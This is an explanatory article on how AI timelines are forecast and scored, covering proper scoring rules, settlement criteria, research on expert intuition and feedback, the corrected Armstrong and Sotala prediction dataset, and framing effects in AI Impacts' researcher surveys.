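# How experts forecast AI timelines: impressions, decomposed models, calibration and interim predictions

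## What an AI timeline forecast is and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline forecast is a statement of when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will first have a given capability. The capability of most interest is doing all or nearly all of the work people do. Writers call it human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence, and they do not always mean the same thing by these names.

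Some forecasters give a single year. A fuller forecast gives a probability for each year, with some probability left over for the distant future and for never. Adding up the yearly probabilities gives a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the capability will exist by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. The median is the date when this curve reaches 50%, and the mode is the most likely year.

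Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions and earn points for them, displays its forecasts in roughly this form. At one point, 1,421 people had answered the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Their combined forecast put a 25% chance on such a system being devised before June 2027, 50% before the end of November 2031 and 75% before late April 2042, with 2.3% left for after 2199. The upper half of the forecast spans far more years than the lower half, which the median of 2031 alone doesn't show.

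People also misread forecasts by confusing one point of the curve with another. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, was named after a mode. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explained that the lead author still considered 2027 the most likely year for an explosive speed-up in AI, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a result from the team's new model at median settings and reported that the experts had pushed back their date. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected to the comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

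### Where the probabilities come from

Forecasters arrive at such a curve in four main ways. The quickest is an impression, in which an expert considers the question as a whole and writes down a year or a probability without stating any data or calculation behind it. In a decomposed model, the forecaster estimates smaller quantities, such as the computing power a capability requires and how fast companies are adding computing power, and combines them by a rule. Trend extension projects a measured series forward on the assumption that its trend will continue. An aggregate pools many people's answers, usually by taking the average or median.

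Real forecasts mix these approaches. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked each AI researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and averaged the curves. The result is an aggregate of impressions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects answers from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its June 2026 results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

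The AI Futures Project's model is a decomposed model that uses a trend as one of its inputs. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version estimated how much computing power this requires, adjusted for better algorithms, using the testing organisation METR's data on how the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, has changed. People still have to use judgement to choose many of the model's settings, and members of the group choose differently and get different dates, but readers can see where some of that judgement enters the forecast.

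### Calibration and discrimination

To check a forecaster, we need a set of predictions with known outcomes. Suppose Ruth and Tom each forecast the same ten events for the coming year, and three of them happen.

Suppose Ruth and Tom forecast the same ten events, and three of them happen. Ruth gives every event a 30% probability. She is perfectly calibrated, because her stated probability matches how often the events happen, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events to expect. Tom gives 60% to the three events that happen and 40% to the seven that don't. He has perfect discrimination, because he gives every event that happens a higher probability than every event that doesn't. But he is poorly calibrated, because all of his 60% events happen and none of his 40% events do.

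Tom's forecasts are more useful than Ruth's, because anyone with a long enough record of them could learn to read his 60% as "almost certainly". Ruth repeats the long-run frequency every day, so relabelling her forecasts would add no information. Weather forecasters call this a climatological forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. Sharpness alone is little evidence of a good forecast, since a forecaster can concentrate probability on the wrong outcome.

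### The Brier and logarithmic scores

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), from the United States Weather Bureau, introduced a single score that covers both qualities. Brier was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by issuing the forecast that will score best instead of the one they believe. To prevent this, he took the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2, but the usual version for yes-or-no events counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, Ruth scores 0.21 and Tom 0.16.

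Squaring matters. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and suppose that the penalty were the plain gap, unsquared. Saying 70% would then cost 0.42 on average (a gap of 0.3 seven times in ten, a gap of 0.7 the other three). Saying 100% would cost only 0.30, so exaggeration would pay. With squared gaps, a forecaster who believes q and says p expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

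The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster cannot reduce it. The term (p − q)² is zero when the stated probability equals the belief and positive otherwise. The expected penalty is now 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for a bluff of 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the honest forecast alone has the lowest expected penalty, as it does here. A forecaster who cares about something other than the expected score, such as attention or finishing first in a contest, may still have reasons to exaggerate.

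The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here are both scores for five invented predictions about a single year:

| Prediction | Stated probability | Happened? | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system scores 90% on a named mathematics test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
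| A named company releases a model for free download | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| A named AI company doubles its revenue | 80% | No | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| A named country passes a licensing law for AI | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| A robot finishes a set household course unaided | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | | | **0.148** | **0.453** |

The revenue prediction accounts for most of the total penalty under either score. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If the forecaster had given the revenue prediction a probability of 99%, its Brier penalty would have risen from 0.64 to 0.98 and its logarithmic penalty from 1.61 to 4.61. At 100%, the Brier penalty would be 1 and the logarithmic penalty would be infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different proper scores can rank the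 same imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is, so anyone comparing forecasters has to choose a score that suits the purpose of the comparison.

An average Brier score also splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To measure miscalibration, we group the forecasts by stated probability and take the squared gap between that probability and how often the events in the group happened. Two of the three 80% events happened, which gives (0.80 − 0.67)², and neither of the 10% events did, which gives (0.10 − 0)². The average, weighted by group size, is 0.015. Discrimination is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's actual frequency and the frequency over all five events, which is 40%. The gaps are 0.67 − 0.40 and 0 − 0.40, and the result is 0.107. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. It is 0.40 ×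 0.60 = 0.24, which is also the score of a forecaster who gives 40% to every event. The total is 0.015 − 0.107 + 0.24 = 0.148, as in the table. This forecaster does better than the constant 40% because the gain from separating likely events from unlikely ones is much larger than the penalty for miscalibration.

Five forecasts are far too few to judge calibration, though. Even if events given a 10% chance really happen 10% of the time, two such events will both fail to happen 81% of the time. Scores are also hard to compare across question sets, because the base-rate term depends on the questions and not on the forecaster's skill. If only one event in twenty happens, a person who gives 5% to everything scores 0.0475, which is much better than 0.148 but requires no insight into any single event. This is why Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters answered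 exactly the same questions. A common adjustment is the skill score, the share of the constant forecaster's penalty that a forecaster avoids, here 1 − 0.148/0.24, or 38%. However, skill scores are generally not proper, so forecasters may have an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe, and that incentive fades only as the number of forecasts grows.

### Scoring a forecast of a date

The same idea extends to dates, because a curve over years is a bundle of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the event will have happened by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on. Once the date is known, a scorer can add up the Brier penalties for each year. With infinitely small steps instead of years, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the integral of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² over all dates x, where F is the forecaster's cumulative curve, y is the actual date, and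 1{y ≤ x} is 1 from that date onwards and 0 before it.

In the next example Nina and Paul both have a median of 2029, and the event happens in 2030.

| By the end of | Nina | Penalty | Paul | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0.01 | 35% | 0.12 |
| 2028 | 30% | 0.09 | 45% | 0.20 |
| 2029 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2030 | 70% | 0.09 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2031 | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2032 | 100% | 0.00 | 65% | 0.12 |
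| **Total so far** | | **0.45** | | **1.06** |

Paul's total is more than twice Nina's and still growing, although a newspaper would have reported the same year for both. The totals are in years, so a forecaster who had been certain of 2029 would have scored exactly 1 for missing by one year. The logarithmic score, in contrast, depends only on the probability given to 2030 itself (20% for Nina, 5% for Paul) and gives no credit for near misses.

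Waghmare and Ziegel define the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean, which a forecast that gives "never" a 5% chance does not have. If the event happens, that 5% adds 0.0025 to the penalty every year without end. The practical solution is to set a final year in advance and count the penalty only up to that year.

When the event has not happened yet, the data are what medical statisticians call right-censored. They meet this problem constantly, since many patients are still alive when a trial ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle of cutting off the forecast at the same date as the observations and scoring what is left. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, Nina's penalty is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and Paul's is 0.12 + 0.20, about 0.33. Two people with the same probabilities up to the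 end of 2028 get the same score, even if one expects the event in 2030 and the other in 2300.

Until the event happens, such a running score also favors forecasts that put it furthest in the future. A person who said "never" has a perfect score of zero at the end of 2028, but a penalty of 3 by the end of 2032, far worse than Nina's or Paul's. Some plausible formulas also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) examines a version of the CRPS that scores the years after the cut-off only if the event happened before it. Claiming that the event is certain to have happened by those years is therefore never penalized, so forecasters get the best score by claiming this whatever they believe.

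### Settlement rules

All of these calculations assume that somebody can tell whether and when the event has happened, which may be hard to tell for "human-level AI". The settlement rule is the written test that decides this, and two reasonable rules can give dates many years apart.

An early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* had a rule with four tests. A single system had to

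- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns only make sense to a reader with some common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
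- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

Either a "confident credible statement" by the developers or a demonstration would settle the question. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts would vote. The answer would be the date when the system was first publicly described.

AI Impacts asked about a much broader capability, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. A program could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to repair a roof or run a hospital ward, so someone can consistently expect the Metaculus event in 2028 and HLMI in 2050. Metaculus later retitled its question to refer to "weakly general"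 AI, which is a more accurate description.

The two rules could give different dates for the same capability. If a company kept a finished system private for a year, Metaculus would use the date of the announcement, but HLMI would already have been feasible. Small differences in wording can also change forecasts substantially. AI Impacts asked separately about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers put it at 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI.

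A precise rule can still fail to measure what forecasters care about. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web, so the question could stay unresolved long after AI can clearly pass the exam. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a different Metaculus definition, which includes robotics, could be both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the definition might not be met until after AI can do remote office work. It also doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The HLMI wording is closer to what people want to know, but it has no list of tasks, no referee and no procedure for deciding the date it was met, so nobody can record the outcome as the 1 or 0 needed to score a forecast.

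## Why timeline forecasters get so little feedback

A weather forecaster who predicts rain for the next day soon finds out whether she was right, but an AI researcher who predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive in 2045 still doesn't know, and may retire before anyone does. Psychologists who study expertise think this difference matters a great deal, because people seem to develop good intuitions mainly by making many judgements and seeing how they turn out.

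### When experience makes intuition accurate

Psychologists of decision making had repeatedly found that experts had poor judgement, while cognitive scientists had repeatedly found that experts outdid novices at almost everything. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. The decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and the cognitive scientists had mostly studied people in stable fields such as physics. In his theory, competence depends partly on the expert's knowledge, traits, skills and strategies, and partly on whether the task has suitable characteristics.

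Among the professions he reviewed, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts showed expertise. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite long experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. For example, an auditor can be an expert on unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

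Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked very well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They agreed that skilled intuition requires two things:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go together with what happens next.
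- The person must have a chance to learn these cues, through long practice with feedback that is fast and unambiguous.

A nurse in a neonatal ward can sometimes tell that an infant has a dangerous infection before a blood test shows it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick infants. A stock trader has no comparable signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands but do better in the long run.

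Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet his feeling of insight into each new candidate was as strong as before. An AI researcher who feels certain of a date could likewise have little ability to predict it.

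Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, distinguished between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, people get accurate and plentiful feedback. Hogarth (2002) points out in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that in a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in answers that are quite wrong. His best-known example is a physician in early 20th-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them with the typhoid he predicted.

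In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they have learned. The more closely the two match, the kinder the environment is. A systematic mismatch makes it wicked, while random noise only makes prediction harder. For example, a personnel manager who only sees how her hires perform never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Predicting beyond the range of past data is another mismatch. Anyone who forecasts human-level AI has to do this, because all their experience comes from systems that fall short of it.

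### Near and distant milestones

The first column of the next table lists ten task characteristics that favor expertise, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012) summarized from this research in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. The other columns give a rough judgement of how well two kinds of AI forecast meet them.

| Characteristic that favors expertise | A named test score within a year | Human-level AI, perhaps decades away |
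|---|---|---|
| The thing judged holds still | No | No |
| It is a thing, not behavior | Partly, since companies' choices matter | Partly, for the same reason |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Yes, if the test is well specified | No |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Often, if there is a steady trend | Doubtful |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes | No |
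| Feedback is available | Yes, within months | Not for years or decades |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | Only for parts of the question |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but some parts may be unknown |
| Decision aids are common | Some | Few, and nobody has tested them on the event itself |

Armstrong and Sotala thought that tolerance for errors was the only condition clearly favorable to forecasting human-level AI. Near and distant forecasts differ most in how often forecasters can repeat them, how much feedback they get, and how well people agree on what would count as a forecast coming true. A researcher who predicts next year's test scores every year can learn from her mistakes, much as a weather forecaster does.

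A forecaster with an excellent record on next year's AI models may learn less from it about 2045 than she thinks. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get ample feedback on short-term judgements and then make long-term ones, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". He thought this made them overconfident, because they knew a great deal about the subject and had often been right about part of it. Researchers have to test separately whether skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones.

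Better records would give forecasters more feedback, but they can't make AI progress more predictable. Kahneman and Klein discuss a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They concluded that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead. If AI progress is like this, forecasters could score their predictions for many years without improving much.

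How predictable AI's arrival is depends partly on what is still missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", meaning progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and "insight", meaning progress that requires new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game studios often miss their release dates, but usually not by much, even though making a game involves plenty of creative work. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis will be proved. With AI, forecasters may not even know which insights they are waiting for. Armstrong and Sotala criticized predictions that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, because the forecasters often didn't show that this speed would be enough without new insights.

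People can sometimes forecast well even when things change rapidly. Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. A steady trend in test scores may be such a pattern while it lasts, so the next point on the trend is much safer to forecast than one twenty years out.

A formula can sometimes replace expert intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with formulas. The formulas were more accurate in about half of the studies and the professionals in only eight, with no difference in the rest. Formulas do well when cues are weak because they use them consistently, while people often judge the same case differently on different days. But building a reliable formula requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar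 cases and some assurance that conditions won't change too much. A forecaster of human-level AI has no past cases to fit a formula to, unlike a hospital with thousands of past patients. The review is therefore better evidence for using formulas on near milestones than on distant ones.

### What stands between a forecast and its outcome

The most obvious obstacle is delay. Of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied, 34 placed the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years in the future. A researcher who makes such a forecast at 35 will be in her fifties when the date comes. She then has time for perhaps one more attempt, and the field may have changed too much for the lesson from the first to be of much use.

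A forecaster who updates her forecast every year for twenty years doesn't get twenty separate tests of her judgment, because all twenty forecasts concern the same event. Surveying a thousand experts doesn't help either, since there is still only one arrival date. Each year without human-level AI gives only a little information. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and another gave it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.8, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 50%. A single coin flip that comes up heads is slightly stronger evidence, favoring a two-headed coin over a fair one by a factor of 2.

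Vague wording makes a prediction hard to score even after its date has passed. To compare the predictions in the dataset, Armstrong had to convert each to a single year. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and had to decide whether phrases like "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Some predictions were about superintelligent AI and others about AI slightly below the human level, and he used their dates unadjusted. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had predicted an "Omega point" around 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala remark that one has to read his paper carefully to work out what would count as one. Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is much easier to check, although people would still have to agree on the version of the test.

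Definitions also change while forecasters wait. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used "AI" for a machine with human-like cognitive abilities, although they admitted that this was old-fashioned and "AGI" was less ambiguous. People now use "AI" for programs on their phones, so anyone scoring an old prediction of "AI by 2020" has to decide which sense the author meant. When Metaculus retitled its question, anyone who had read the old title as a forecast of human-level AI had to revise that reading. Forecasters can also change definitions to protect their reputations. After a machine passes a test, they can say the test never measured real intelligence, or after a missed deadline, that they had meant systems that already exist.

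Many forecasts are never scored. People make them over lunch or in talks, and later remember the ones that went well. Published forecasts are not a representative sample. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases toward early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Someone who scored only published forecasts could therefore conclude that the whole field was too optimistic, when the cautious researchers had published less.

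The rewards for forecasting may also have little to do with accuracy. A striking date can bring an expert attention now, while the consequences of being wrong come decades later, if at all. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a popular explanation for why so many people predict AI in about twenty years: the date is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current career. The cluster of predictions fits this explanation but doesn't show what motivated the predictors. Armstrong and Sotala rejected another theory, that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Klein's experts, such as weather forecasters and engineers, have quite different incentives. They face clear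 feedback and direct consequences for errors, and they typically refuse to make judgements outside their area.

### How many settled forecasts it takes

Even with perfect records and settlement rules, a forecaster needs a fair number of outcomes before she can detect a calibration problem. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to each of n independent events. If she is well calibrated, the share that happens will be 70% on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the random deviation) of

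√(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

Now suppose that only half of the events happen. The gap of 20 percentage points equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.2² = 21.

Two standard errors is a common threshold for judging that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If 60% of the events happen, the gap is half as large and she needs four times as many cases, or 84.

These numbers are on the low side. If her events happen half the time, 21 cases will produce a gap of two standard errors only about half the time, because luck can also make the gap smaller. To have an 80% chance of catching the problem, she would need about 45 cases, or about 177 if the true rate is 60%. Extreme overconfidence is easier to detect. A calibrated forecaster who gives 95% to each of three independent events has a 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, chance of seeing none of them happen.

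The harder requirement is independence. AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, since the same few companies, the same chips and often the same models are behind many of them. A drop in investment could delay progress in mathematics, programming and robotics at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then the variance of the share that happens is larger than it would be for independent events by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. This means that n milestones carry as much information as

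n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 30 milestones with a correlation of 0.3, the result is 30 / 9.7, or about 3. The table shows how this number depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between outcomes | 30 milestones count as | 100 milestones count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

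However many milestones the forecaster adds, they can't be equivalent to more than 1/r independent cases, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20, one short of the 21 she needs. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and real milestones won't all have the same correlation. But she learns much less from thirty benchmark predictions for the same December than she would from thirty independent ones. She can learn more from predictions about different years and different causes, such as chip production, laws and medical trials.

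Finding out who is good at forecasting also takes a lot of data. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that, if resources allow, tournament organizers start with thousands of forecasters and give them many questions. Nobody can test forecasters this way on the arrival of human-level AI.

### The 95 predictions and a misread column

Since feedback is scarce, Armstrong and Sotala looked for indirect signs of expertise in old predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, 95 of which included a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala asked whether experts agreed with one another and whether their dates differed from other people's.

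Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common. In each such pair, at least one prediction must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of these predictions had to be poor. But reducing each forecast to a single year hides any uncertainty its author expressed, and we can't tell from the spread whether some group was better than the rest.

Armstrong and Sotala's more famous claim was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They suggested that experts and non-experts might be using similar psychological procedures, and that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons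 of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), again described expert judgement of AI timelines as poor.

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the comparison of experts and non-experts instead used a column for how people had arrived at their predictions. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant that an expert relied on unexplained intuition or that a non-expert relied on experts. In the dataset, 62 predictions had this entry and 33 did not, the same numbers Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Experts who gave a model or an argument were therefore counted as "non-experts".

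Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the mathematician I. J. Good all had predictions in both the expert and non-expert groups. These duplicates made up only a little over 10% of the data, so they were not the main problem, but Grace found other doubtful cases too. For example, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

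Both authors accepted the correction. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) wrote that he had coded the data one way and that a misunderstanding about what it meant had led to the flawed conclusion. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

Armstrong then recounted an edited version of the dataset by the predictors' actual field:

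| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and half of the people outside all three fields expected to wait more than 75 years. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so optimism could have brought AGI researchers into the field, and their shorter timelines don't show that they know more.

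The correction doesn't affect the wide disagreement between predictions, because the spread of dates doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Every group except "others" also still favors dates one to three decades away, at least by Armstrong's reading of his sparse data. The similarity with failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. By 2012, a prediction could only have failed if its date had already passed, so the list of failures could include a 1970 prediction of AI in 20 years but not one of AI in 100 years. This selection partly explains why the failures cluster at fairly short intervals.

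The dataset no longer supports the claim that experts know no more about AI timelines than non-experts. Grace didn't have time to classify everyone properly and repeat the comparison. Even a proper comparison would have shown only whether the groups' dates differ, not which dates were more accurate, because none of the predictions had yet come true. Her organization guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but could still be fairly informative.

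## What surveys show about experts' unaided answers

Unlike a collection of published predictions, a survey can reach researchers who would never volunteer a forecast, and all of them answer the same question at the same time. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents spend about 15 minutes on a questionnaire that covers many other topics, so most of their dates are probably impressions.

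### How three answers become a date

In the 2023 round, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* how they turned the answers into a single date.

A random half of the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both halves had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

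The team then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, and its path depends on two numbers, its shape and its scale. For someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, the median answers in 2023, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, with 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. It also gives probabilities that the person never stated, such as 24% at 10 years.

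Finally, the team averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%, and it may not match anybody's median. If one researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it 20%, their average is 50%, even though the first expects it well before 2047 and the second well after.

### The dates in four rounds

The surveys also asked about the full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation, whereas HLMI covers every task. The table shows when each combined forecast reaches 50%.

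| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | More than 60 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI to 2060, so Grace and colleagues describe the next survey's date as 13 years earlier rather than 12.

AI Impacts reported the last round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which came out in September 2026, more than 18 months after respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because it draws its sample from conferences and journals where these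 companies publish less and less.

Katja Grace has led all four rounds. In *FAQ*, her 2025 defence of the survey's methods, she explains that a response rate of about 10% is what earlier research would predict for a mailing list of this size. In 2023 the rate was 15%, and her team looked up details of many people who hadn't answered. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

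The 13-year drop in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 came after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave researchers good reason to reconsider. But their forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 dates moved later. This is partly because researchers expected most of these tasks within ten years, and near dates have less room to move. Still, HLMI includes all such tasks, and it's hard to tell from these answers why its date moved so much when most of the task dates barely moved.

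### Asking for a year or for a probability

A researcher with a settled view of HLMI should give consistent answers to both versions of the question. If she says 20 years when asked how long it will take for HLMI to become 50% likely, she should say 50% when asked how likely HLMI is within 20 years. Each respondent answered only one version, but the team assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

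Experts gave different forecasts depending on how the question was asked. In a 2016 survey, respondents who were asked when an AI milestone would have a 50% chance of having been reached gave a date 40 years away, while those who were asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%.

The 2023 answers show the same pattern. The raw medians below come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of that round for AI Impacts.

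| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The typical respondent asked to name a year expected a 50% chance of HLMI after 20 years, while the typical respondent asked to name a probability gave 30% for 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves separately for each group, and found that asking for a probability instead of a year doubled the time until a 50% chance, from 17 years to 34.

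The effect also appears for a single familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" can't fully explain it. Experts were asked when machines could replace retail salespeople. Of those who named the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later. Of those who instead gave a probability for 2043, the median answer was exactly 50%, so about half of them thought the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or later.

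These gaps suggest that many respondents had no forecast in mind before they were asked for one, and built an answer from the years or probabilities in the question. A firmly held forecast would be unlikely to shift by 17 years because of how a question was phrased. Someone asked for the probability within 10 years may start by thinking how short that is, and then raise her probability too little for 20 and 40 years. If she is instead asked for the date that corresponds to a 10% probability, she has to imagine the earliest plausible date, and may then set her other dates too close to it. The survey data can't show whether people reason this way.

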